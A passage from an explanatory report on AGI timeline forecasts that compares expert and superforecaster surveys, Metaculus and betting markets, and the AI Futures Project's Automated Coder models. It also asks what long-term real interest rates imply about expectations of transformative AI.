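In the first three waves, superforecasters and experts mostly agreed, and where they didn't, superforecasters tended to expect slower progress. By Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, this no longer held for AGI. For its question on when most panelists will agree that AGI exists, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

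- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

A footnote to the institute's post describes AGI differently, as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in an occupation is usually well above the 90th percentile, so anyone who reads only the footnote may think the forecast is about a more capable system than it is.

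The median superforecaster gave an 80% chance that the panel will agree before 2100, the same as the median expert. The superforecasters' conditional median was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, a small gap compared with the 26 years between the experts' own 25% and 75% dates. The superforecasters also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks slightly sooner than the experts did, which is consistent with their earlier AGI date. Still, it is safer to say that the two groups now roughly agree than that superforecasters have become the more optimistic group.

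### Why the two studies don't line up

The order of the two groups could have reversed between 2022 and 2026 without anyone changing their mind, because the two studies used different kinds of experts. The tournament's experts included specialists in nuclear weapons and disease as well as people who study existential risk. LEAP recruited its experts for their work on AI, its economics or its policy. If existential-risk researchers expect advanced AI sooner than economists do, for example, the tournament's experts would have given earlier dates than LEAP's even if both had answered on the same day.

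The years are even harder to compare. A system could pass the tournament's four tests and still be useless to an accounting firm. LEAP's 2047 is also a conditional median, while a tournament forecaster could name any year, and the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was 2120. LEAP's unconditional median would be several years later, closer to 2060. Tournament entrants also debated in teams for months, while LEAP panelists fill in a survey.

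The 2022 follow-up survey may be a better guide to whether superforecasters have changed their views. In that survey, they gave a 13% chance that AI able to fully replace human labor, or transform the world to the same degree, would exist by 2070. Their 2026 answers imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047 (half of 80%), which is about three times as high for a date 23 years earlier. The two results aren't directly comparable, because LEAP's definition is easier to meet, since it leaves out physical work, and some of the respondents are different. But if superforecasters' views had not changed at all, the change in definition would have to explain a large part of this increase.

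### The scenario question

LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 28% for the slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant, and 23% for the rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The institute first reported these figures as the probabilities that experts gave to each scenario, although the question hadn't asked for those.

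Yarrow Bouchard, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mistake. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, then worked through why it matters. The institute's report had mixed up three quantities:

- the probability that progress will be rapid
- the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice
- the share of panelists who will choose "rapid"

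They can differ even for someone who reasons perfectly. Take an expert who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would then choose "rapid" with 90% probability, but would also choose it by mistake with 20% probability if progress were not rapid. Her probability that the panel chooses "rapid" is:

0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

The share of panelists a forecaster expects to choose "rapid" can differ from the probability she gives to rapid progress. Suppose she gives it a chance of about 20%, and expects 49 of the 57 panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 13 if it doesn't. The institute scored answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of those two numbers, weighted by how likely she thinks each case is, which is a little over a third of the panel. A reader who took that share as her probability of rapid progress would greatly overestimate it.

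Few panelists probably made this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, most of it describing the scenarios, and one superforecaster, David Mathers, said publicly that he had misread it. Some of the answers may therefore be actual probabilities of rapid progress, but nobody can tell which.

The institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, who leads the research, defended asking about the panel. He argued that people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress was, whereas the institute can count the panel's votes and reward whoever predicted them. He also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions. titotal accepts both points but thinks the institute should also have asked for the probability directly, because a forecast of 50% could come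 from someone who trusts the panel or from someone who thinks it will vote at random. The report now describes the question accurately, but readers still can't tell from the answers how likely the panelists thought the rapid scenario was.

Bouchard also objects that even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress. In it, robots make coffee and load dishwashers in some homes by 2030, while forecasters on Metaculus expect a reliable general household robot in mid-2032. Panelists had no option for less progress, so the 28% for the slow scenario includes anyone expected to choose it only because it was the closest match.

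Good Judgment, the company behind the superforecaster list, has also criticized how the institute presents its results. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) rejects the word "bullish" for superforecasters' views on when AI will beat their forecasting benchmark, and argues that the full report on LEAP's fifth wave gives a very different picture from the institute's summary. Good Judgment has a business interest in the reputation of human forecasters, but the scenario question is a separate reason to check LEAP's headlines against the wording of the questions.

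The Forecasting Research Institute still uses the scenarios, but in a safer way. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), on the ninth wave, reports how likely panelists think various disasters are if progress is slow or rapid. This is safer because panelists are told to assume the scenario, so they don't have to guess how anyone will vote.

The AGI question in Wave 8 still depends on the panel's opinion. Its answer is a probability, which avoids the confusion between a probability and a share of votes. But the 80% is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists, and they might agree years after it arrives, or wrongly agree before. Murphy and colleagues have committed to running the panel for at least three years, so it may no longer exist in 2047.

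## What forecasting platforms, betting markets and specialist forecasters expect

People who follow AI closely and volunteer forecasts mostly expect AGI sooner than published researchers or superforecasters do. In late October 2026 the median on Metaculus for the stricter of its two AGI questions was November 2030, about twenty years before the conditional median from LEAP's experts that spring. Two weeks later the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace a company's human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. People also bet on AGI, but the price of a bet that may take ten years to settle is weak evidence of what traders believe.

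### How Metaculus combines predictions

Metaculus users answer a date question by spreading probability over the possible dates, and they can change their forecast at any time. The Decoder notes that the site's scoring system gives them a reason to update.

Metaculus builds its community forecast from each person's latest curve. It numbers the curves from oldest to newest, gives curve number n a weight proportional to e^√n, and averages them with those weights. The published date is the median of the averaged curve.

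These weights heavily favor recent forecasts. On a question with 1,900 forecasts, the newest 60 carry about half of the weight and the newest 200 carry about 90%. The number of forecasters shown beside a question is therefore a poor guide to how many people determine its current median. The weighting stops forecasts that people made in 2022 and never updated from holding the median date back. But it also lets a couple of hundred people who log in after an impressive launch move the median a long way, even if everyone else would have kept their forecasts the same.

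Metaculus users don't have to pass any test of skill, and some of them are now AIs. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, with other AIs in second and fifth place. The Cup's questions resolve within months, so the result has little bearing on AGI dates.

### The two AGI questions

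In *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, the Metaculus user Anthony (2020) asked when a single system would pass four tests. It must convince judges in a text conversation that it is human, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, beat three-quarters of students on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. If no system qualifies sooner, the question is scheduled to resolve on 1 January 2200.

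The stricter question, about the first "general AI system", has four harder tests. Three cover skills similar to those tested in the 2022 tournament: conversation with judges (who can send images and audio as well as text), questions across many subjects, and programming. The fourth requires the system to control a robot that assembles a detailed model car from written instructions. Software that could do every office job would fail if it couldn't build the car. A system could also pass all four tests without being able to run a project for a month.

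Metaculus showed these forecasts on 26 October 2026:

| Question | Median | Middle 50% of the probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 | about 1,800 |
| General AI | 8 November 2030 | 26 March 2028 to October 2036 | about 1,900 |

In July the medians had been August 2028 and October 2032.

The first range starts a month before the date of the reading, so the community put a 25% chance on weakly general AI having already been announced, even though the question was still open. Some users may think that an existing model would qualify if somebody ran all four tests on it, and others may not have updated their forecasts. AI companies have little reason to demonstrate that a new model can learn a video game from 1984, so part of the uncertainty in this forecast is about whether anyone will run the tests and publish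 the results.

On another question, the median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will appear 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. The most likely explanations are that some users expect superintelligent software before AI can build a model car, or that the users who answered one question disagree with those who answered the other. However, medians don't add up exactly, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question.

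Only 35 people forecast how fast world output will grow five years after AGI. Their median is 7.4% a year, with a middle range of 3.4% to 11.6%. That median is more than double the usual rate, but far below the growth that would be expected if machines did all the work and kept making more of themselves. With so few responses, we can't infer from their answers what the 1,900 users behind the 2030 date expect.

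### Why betting markets are weak evidence about distant dates

On a prediction market, a typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 50 cents corresponds roughly to a 50% chance. Traders use dollars on Kalshi, a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar on Polymarket, and play money on Manifold.

Traders in real-money markets can profit from finding mispriced questions that settle soon. According to the Hindustan Times, the forecasting company FutureSearch gained 6% on a $100,000 portfolio at Kalshi between June and September by betting where its AI's forecasts differed from the market price.

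A contract on AGI within ten years is different. Someone who buys it gives up the interest that the money could have earned, pays a fee, and risks a dispute over whether AGI has arrived. She should buy only if the probability p that she gives to the event satisfies

p > (c + f) × (1 + r)^T ÷ (1 − d)

Here c is the price, f the fee, r the interest rate on a safe bond, T the number of years until payment, and d the chance that a dispute or a failed exchange costs her money she should have won.

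Suppose a contract that pays $1 in ten years if AGI has arrived by then trades at 50 cents, and safe bonds pay 4% a year. Over ten years, 50 cents in bonds would grow to 74 cents, so a buyer needs to believe that AGI has at least a 74% chance of arriving in time. A fee of 2 cents raises the threshold to 77%, and a 5% risk of losing a deserved payout raises it to 81%. A trader betting against AGI at 50 cents faces the same costs, so she should do so only if she thinks its chance is below 19%. The price could therefore stay at 50 cents whether every trader put the chance at 25% or at 75%. For an undisputed contract that settles in a month, the buyer's threshold is only about 52%.

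Low prices are especially hard to correct. If a contract on an event that certainly won't happen costs 5 cents, betting against it costs 95 cents and returns $1. Over ten years that is a total gain of about 5%, compared with 48% from the bonds.

Some of this is avoidable. An exchange can pay interest on the money in open bets, and a trader can sell early if others come to agree with her. Someone who bets on AGI also gets paid as soon as it arrives, so if she expects it within three years or not at all, her threshold falls from 81% to 62%. Someone betting against AGI has to wait the full ten years, which tends to keep prices for early AGI too high. But as with bets on interest rates, the winnings from a bet on AGI may come too late to be of use.

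Disputes are a serious risk because traders could agree on everything a system does and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that people on prediction markets and Metaculus keep exploiting the wording of questions. An exchange can reduce the risk by basing a contract on an announcement, such as a company's claim to have built AGI, but the price then depends on what the company's executives and lawyers are willing to claim. For example, Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would call GPT-5 AGI within 30 days of its release, and the question resolved "no".

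Manifold uses play money, so its traders don't give up bond interest when they bet, although they can't use a stake tied up for ten years for other bets. Its market *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the rules of the stricter Metaculus question. In April 2026 its price implied an expected year of 2036, but only 23 people had traded. Because an expected year is an average, not a median, the figure may reflect much the same beliefs as a Metaculus median that falls in an earlier year.

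Traders on Manifold's market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* bet on whether the system that settles the Metaculus question will fall short of real AGI. Seven people had traded, and the price implied a 76% chance that it would. The market's creator will decide the outcome based on whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

### How the AI Futures Project reaches earlier dates

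The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The project's forecasts start with a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Such an AI could arrive well before AGI.

The team's original method extends the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that models can complete, until it reaches the horizon that an Automated Coder is assumed to need. In the forecast's April edition, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo assumed that the horizon doubles every 4 months and that the milestone requires one-year tasks at 80% reliability. He had previously assumed a doubling time of 5.5 months and a requirement of three-year tasks.

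A simplified version shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose the best model today can do one-hour tasks at 80% reliability. Reaching a working year, about 2,000 hours, would take 11 doublings, or 44 months at 4 months each. Under the earlier assumptions, it would take 12.6 doublings and 69 months. Changing only the doubling time shortens the forecast by 19 months, and changing only the required horizon shortens it by 9.

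The full model adds a feedback loop. It tracks "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in software. As AI does more of the research, faster software improvements make effective compute grow faster, so the next system arrives sooner than it would on the plain trend. Between the previous forecast and April, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's moved earlier by a similar amount.

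By August the team was less happy relying on time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They therefore added a method that extrapolates AI companies' revenue and another, which they prefer, that uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

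If U is the uplift, engineers with no useful AI have U = 1, so the method assumes that U − 1 grows exponentially. With a doubling time of D months, the wait is:

D × log₂[(U at the milestone − 1) ÷ (U today − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today and 20 at the milestone, with a doubling time of 5 months. The formula gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the milestone in May 2028.

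The estimate of today's uplift is the weakest part of the calculation. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in an April survey, which would reduce the wait to about 13 months. A METR study published in February measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would make the wait 33 months. The formula can therefore date the Automated Coder from September 2027 to May 2029, depending on the measurement used.

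The three forecasters combined the methods and then adjusted the result by judgement:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's date is later partly because he allows for mistakes he hasn't found. When an earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, he chose 2030 instead, and he now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. The dates assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without laws or voluntary pauses to slow it down. Someone who expects such delays but accepts everything else would put the Automated Coder later than the table shows.

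### The November 2026 revision

On 5 November METR published an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself.

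Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took the report to mean that AI progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. In August, even their model with Kokotajlo's settings had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

They responded by discarding the model's simulated futures that didn't match the new figure. The remaining futures gave a median of February 2027 for a "Superhuman AI Researcher", meaning AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Previously, Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030. The forecasters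 also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

A large revision was reasonable after such a surprise, but the February 2027 figure is less convincing. Simulations that pass such a strict filter have unusual settings, and if the model's structure is wrong, they can match today's speed but forecast next year's poorly. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but could not reach a firm conclusion. They don't rely on the filtered result alone, but most of their simpler methods also extrapolate a recent acceleration.

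The main evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might hold progress back. That analysis is very important for judging whether the acceleration will continue. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, he agrees that forecast dates should move earlier but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

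### Are these forecasts better than the surveys?

They are certainly more up to date. The latest large survey of researchers was in December 2024, while Metaculus users can react to a new model the same day. The direction of recent errors also favors them. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

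Forecasters can also correct an explicit model piece by piece. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that publishes research on AI, explains that the first AI 2027 model didn't account for improvements getting harder to find once researchers have made the easy ones. Correcting this added one to two years to the forecast. Readers couldn't detect the same omission in a survey answer that gives only a year, such as "2035".

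The usual objection is that these forecasters are self-selected, since few people forecast AGI in their spare time unless they already think it is important and fairly near. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records who had studied AI closely, gave about a 28% chance of AGI by 2030. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, who were not chosen for an interest in AI, were far more cautious. Studying the subject may have taught Samotsvety something the others missed, or people who already expected AGI soon may have been more likely to study it. The forecasts alone don't show which explanation is right, but the gap between the two groups is a good reason not to treat the Metaculus median as the opinion of forecasters in general.

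Participants may also copy one another. Metaculus shows users the community forecast, and someone with no strong view can easily settle near it. The 1,900 forecasts therefore represent fewer than 1,900 independent opinions, although copying alone would slow changes in the median and wouldn't push it earlier. Specialists influence each other as well. The AI Futures Project says Kokotajlo chose a 5-month doubling time for uplift, longer than the survey data implied, partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and another researcher. Taking their views into account may have improved his estimate, but it makes agreement between his forecast and Lifland's less informative.

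The most important technical objection to the specialist forecasts is that they depend on too narrow a trend. In the podcast episode *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recorded in July, Rob Wiblin (2026) argues that METR's tasks are unusually clean and mostly involve programming, which is only part of AI research. METR also compares models with people who have never seen the code, and a regular employee might finish some tasks in a tenth of the time. A model could therefore pass a "two-day" test and still be unable to do two days of an employee's normal work.

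The AI Futures Project can reply that it now uses three methods, which gave similar dates in August. Their agreement made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the team acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views. Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his own inputs. Three months later, the acceleration at Anthropic surprised the team, so the agreement between methods did not prevent a large error, though this time the team had expected too little acceleration.

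*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, tests the trend against data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Naam finds that the length of real tasks AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or METR's trend implied. This is strong evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of ordinary work, but weaker evidence against the November forecast, which relies mainly on how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Naam uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't published task records as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders can't yet tell whether work at Anthropic would show the same slow growth.

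## What long-term interest rates imply about AI timelines

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in January 2023 that an expectation of transformative AI would push up long-term real interest rates. Governments were borrowing cheaply at the time. At the end of 2022, the United States could borrow for 30 years at 1.6% above inflation. In autumn 2021, Britain had sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of −2.4%, so the buyers agreed to get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lent.

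The argument is about transformative AI, a more extreme event than AGI as most surveys define it. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic version of the argument, defines AI as transformative if it raises growth in world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. An investor could expect AI to do every office job by 2035 without expecting either outcome.

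### How growth and extinction enter the interest rate

Suppose a saver is deciding whether to spend one more dollar today or lend it for a year. She should keep lending until the repayment is worth exactly as much to her as the dollar is now. The repayment is worth less if she is impatient, if she may not be alive to receive it, or if she will be richer by then and need it less. If C is her consumption this year and C′ her consumption next year, the break-even condition is:

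1 = (1 + r) × e^(−ρ) × (1 − x) × the average of (C′ ÷ C)^(−γ)

When growth varies around its average in a bell curve, this simplifies to:

r ≈ ρ + x + γg − ½γ²v

- r is the real interest rate.
- ρ is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later.
- x is the yearly chance of extinction.
- γ is risk aversion, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. At γ = 1, someone twice as rich values it half as much, and at γ = 2, a quarter as much.
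- g is the expected yearly growth of consumption per person.
- v is the variance of that growth, a measure of how uncertain it is.

Suppose ρ, the rate at which people discount the future, is 1% a year, and γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1. With no risk of extinction, economic growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of about 3%, and growth of 30% gives about 31%. A 1% yearly chance of extinction adds one percentage point to either rate.

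The last term is negative because people save more when they fear a bad year. It is tiny for the ordinary ups and downs of a rich economy, about 0.02 points if growth typically strays 2 points from its average and γ is 1. But when it is uncertain whether transformative AI will arrive, the possible growth rates don't follow a bell curve, and the simplified formula can be very inaccurate. Suppose there is a 20% chance of 30% growth for the next 30 years and an 80% chance of 2% growth. Average growth is 7.6%, so the formula without its last term gives a 30-year rate of 8.6%, while the correct rate is about 3.7%.

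### What a 30-year bond can reveal

A simple bond shows why the answer is so low. It makes a single payment of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. At a real yield of 3%, it costs $407 today. Investors then come to believe there is a 20% chance that the payment will be almost worthless to them, because they will be either dead or extremely rich by then. Which of the two they expect makes no difference to the price, as *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains.

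The bond is now worth having in only 80% of cases, so investors will pay about $325 for it. Spread over 30 years, the lower price raises the yield to just over 3.7%. For any probability p, the rise in the yearly yield is:

−ln(1 − p) ÷ 30

| Chance that the payment is almost worthless | Rise in the 30-year yield | New yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4 points | 3.4% |
| 20% | 0.7 points | 3.7% |
| 50% | 2.3 points | 5.3% |
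| 80% | 5.4 points | 8.4% |
| 95% | 10.0 points | 13.0% |

The payment can fairly be called "almost worthless" if AI arrives well before the bond matures. Ten years of 30% growth would make the holder about 14 times richer, so at γ = 1 an extra dollar would be worth about a fourteenth as much to her. If AI arrives in year 29, the payment keeps most of its value and the yield rises by less than the table shows.

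Chow and colleagues report much larger effects, mainly because they assume much higher probabilities. Their model gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8% with no prospect of transformative AI and 5.9% with probabilities based on Ajeya Cotra's 2022 forecast. They describe that forecast as a 45% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but its yearly probabilities continue after that and add up to about 63% by 2052. Applying the shortcut above to 63% gives a rise of 3.3 percentage points, close to the model's 3.1.

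In the model, a 50% chance of transformative AI within five years would raise the 30-year interest rate by 13 percentage points. This assumes that the yearly chance never falls, which implies a chance of about 98% within 30 years. A forecaster could also give a 50% chance within five years but think that if transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, current methods have failed and it won't arrive for generations. That view would raise the rate by only 2.3 points. A 20% chance by 2043 would raise it by 1.1 points, and a 10% chance by 0.5.

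Long-term rates can therefore show that investors are far from certain of transformative AI, but not whether they give it a 20% chance or none. American 30-year real rates rose by two percentage points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues themselves attributed mostly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Rates also reveal little about which outcome investors expect, because changing the chance that transformative AI causes extinction from 0% to 100% raises the model's 30-year rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%.

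Ten-year bonds are a better test of very short timelines. If investors saw a 50% chance of AI arriving early enough to make a ten-year bond's payment almost worthless, the bond's yield would rise by 6.9 percentage points. One-year loans are nearly useless for testing timelines, because borrowers repay them long before most forecasters expect AI to have dramatic effects. The 2023 paper *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* mistakenly treats a one-year real rate of 1.2% as incompatible with AGI in the next 20 years.

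The effect is also smaller if AGI brings growth that is fast but below 30% a year, such as the Metaculus median of 7.4%. A 50% chance of 7.4% growth instead of 2% over the last 20 years of a 30-year bond would raise the bond's yield by about 1.3 percentage points at γ = 1. An investor could therefore agree with Metaculus's early dates for AGI and still accept a fairly ordinary yield.

### Do interest rates rise when people expect growth?

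The argument requires evidence that savers respond to expected growth. Real rates were hard to measure in earlier studies because researchers had to subtract an estimate of expected inflation from the rates on ordinary bonds. Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds where they could. For a wider sample of 89 countries, they subtracted professional forecasters' ten-year inflation predictions from ordinary bond yields. They also subtracted an estimate of the extra interest lenders charge governments that might default.

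Countries and periods with higher expected growth did have higher real rates. Each extra percentage point of expected growth went with real rates about 0.6 points higher in the inflation-linked bond data, but only about 0.2 points higher in the wider sample. When the economists compared changes over time instead of levels, all the estimates were positive, and the average across those comparisons and both samples was a little over 0.5.

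However, expected growth explained only about a quarter of the differences in interest rates in the inflation-linked data, 1% in the wider sample, and never more than 10% of the changes over time. The economists also excluded cases in which the growth forecast moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, to keep out periods of turmoil. The results therefore describe small changes in expectations, and applying them to a jump from 2% growth to 30% means extrapolating far beyond the data. But even the weakest estimate, a 0.2-point rise in interest rates per point of growth, would imply a rise of more than five points if investors were certain of that jump.

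High real rates have also tended to come before faster growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This evidence is weaker than the number of data points suggests, because the ten-year periods overlap and the four economies tend to boom and slump together. None of these comparisons shows that expected growth causes high rates. The 2023 paper listed a test using patent announcements as still in progress, but the abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Invest's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), claims a causal effect.

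### Real yields in late 2026

Rates are no longer low. According to *US-Anleihen* (2026), an article on a German investment site, US inflation-linked bonds yielded 2.58% over five years, 2.78% over ten and 3.19% over thirty on 23 November 2026. The 30-year yield is twice what it was when Chow and colleagues made their argument. Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026) lists a long-run average of 1.14% and a low of −0.44% in November 2021.

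If AI accounted for the whole rise in the yield since the end of 2022, the bond calculation would imply that investors now see about a 38% chance of transformative AI within 30 years. But if the rate without AI would be 2.8%, as in Chow and colleagues' model, the implied chance is 11%. Nobody can observe what the rate would be without AI, so we can't tell from the yield alone which figure is closer.

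Investors and economists mostly give other reasons for the rise. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes the increase during 2026 mainly to an inflation shock. Chinn's *Is It Real?* (2026) finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields since late February was in real yields, not expected inflation. These explanations are compatible because holders of inflation-linked bonds, though already protected from rising prices, demand a higher return when they expect the central bank to raise rates to fight inflation. In November, traders were almost certain that the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, would raise its rate in December. They also seemed to expect it to bring inflation down. According to *US-Inflationsanleihen* (2026), the gap between ordinary and inflation-linked ten-year yields at an auction that month implied that inflation would average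 only 2.15% over ten years, well below its current rate.

Government debt is another likely cause, because a government that borrows more has to attract more savers. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) tests several explanations for the rise of about one percentage point since 2020 in the natural rate, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. It adds up the natural rate's movements in the three days around each piece of important news. News about taxes, spending and deficits accounted for about 20% of the rise, and central-bank meetings accounted for none. The estimated natural rate fell around releases of major AI models. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rise a puzzle, though they acknowledge that they had few years of data and may have picked the wrong events.

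AI can also raise rates without anyone expecting 30% growth. In the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast recorded in March, Halperin says that companies borrowing to build data centres are probably already pushing rates up, though he attributes most of the rise since the pandemic to monetary policy and the fight against inflation. He also says that rates rule out a confident market forecast of explosive growth soon, but that it would be hard to tell with his method whether investors expected growth of 5% rather than 2% or 3%.

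Senior central bankers disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch quote Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to lead companies to invest more and households to save less, which would raise the natural rate. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, think AI will expand what the economy can produce and hold inflation down, leaving room for lower rates.

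### Reasons people might go on saving

The formula depends on an extra dollar becoming less valuable as people get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing", since it brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. Someone who already has all the food and furniture she wants may still save eagerly if she expects that in 2045 she will be able to buy an extra 20 years of healthy life.

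Chow and colleagues accept that this could break the link between growth and interest rates. They cite a proof by the economist Philip Trammell that a steady supply of new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable however rich people become. The link could also break if people cared only about being richer than their neighbours, since growth that enriched everybody equally would leave nobody feeling richer. In either case, the risk of extinction would still raise rates. Past growth also brought plenty of new goods, yet in the economists' data real rates still tended to be higher when people expected more growth. But AI might bring an unusually large share of new goods, and past data can't show how savers would respond to that.

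A higher chance of extinction makes saving less attractive, because savings have no value to the saver if she dies and full value if she lives. This calculation already accounts for the critics' objection that a saver who thinks extinction is likely may plan for survival anyway, since her plans matter only if she lives. Chow and colleagues give the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and can borrow $10 at no interest. On average she expects to repay $5, so she should borrow.

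People seem to behave somewhat like this when their own lives are at risk. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi and raised life expectancy, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. But these people expected the world to carry on after they died, which is different from expecting everyone to die together.

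There is little evidence on how shared danger affects saving, and the economists' two accounts of it conflict. In their January 2023 post, they wrote that people who feared nuclear war during the Cold War saved less. In the November paper, they wrote that several studies linked greater fear to more saving and only a comparison of 19 countries pointed the other way. Nuclear war is also an imperfect comparison, because many people would expect to survive it in a ruined economy. They would have good reason to save beforehand, which would lower real rates. Investors who expect AI to cause a disaster short of extinction could therefore push rates in the opposite direction from investors who expect it to kill everyone.

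The risk of stagnation could also mask the effect of possible transformative AI on interest rates. If growth stops, people will be poorer than they expected and will value their savings more, so this risk makes them accept lower rates today. Chow and colleagues tested this by adding a 20% chance that growth falls to zero by 2053. With Cotra's probabilities, the prospect of AI still raised the 30-year rate by 2.1 percentage points.

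The check is less reassuring for someone who thinks transformative AI is possible but unlikely. If there is a 20% chance that AI makes the earlier bond's payment almost worthless, a 20% chance that growth stops now, and a 60% chance that growth continues at 1.8%, the yield rises by 0.2 points instead of 0.7 at γ = 1. At γ = 2, it falls by about 0.6 points. Investors could therefore take transformative AI seriously and still accept lower rates than if they were certain of ordinary growth.

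### Competing for wealth before AI arrives

So far, everyone has gained equally from AI. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, considers what happens if the wages that people lose to AI go to whoever is richest when it arrives. In his model, the arrival of transformative AI raises productivity growth to 30% a year and replaces all human workers. Each household then receives a share of the AI labor in proportion to

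(its capital ÷ the average household's capital)^λ

The exponent λ sets how strongly a household's share of AI labor depends on its wealth. At λ = 0, every household gets the same share. At λ = 1, a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labor, and at λ = 2 it gets 21% more.

Every household therefore tries to own more capital than the others before AI arrives. Since they all do this, none gains an advantage, and they all consume less than they would like. Interest rates rise because only productive capital, such as a stake in a factory, counts towards a household's share of AI labor. Money lent to someone else doesn't count, so households will lend only if the interest makes up for the AI labor they give up.

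Maresca ran the model with two sets of AI dates, one based on Cotra's forecasts and one on Metaculus. It gave these real interest rates for the first year:

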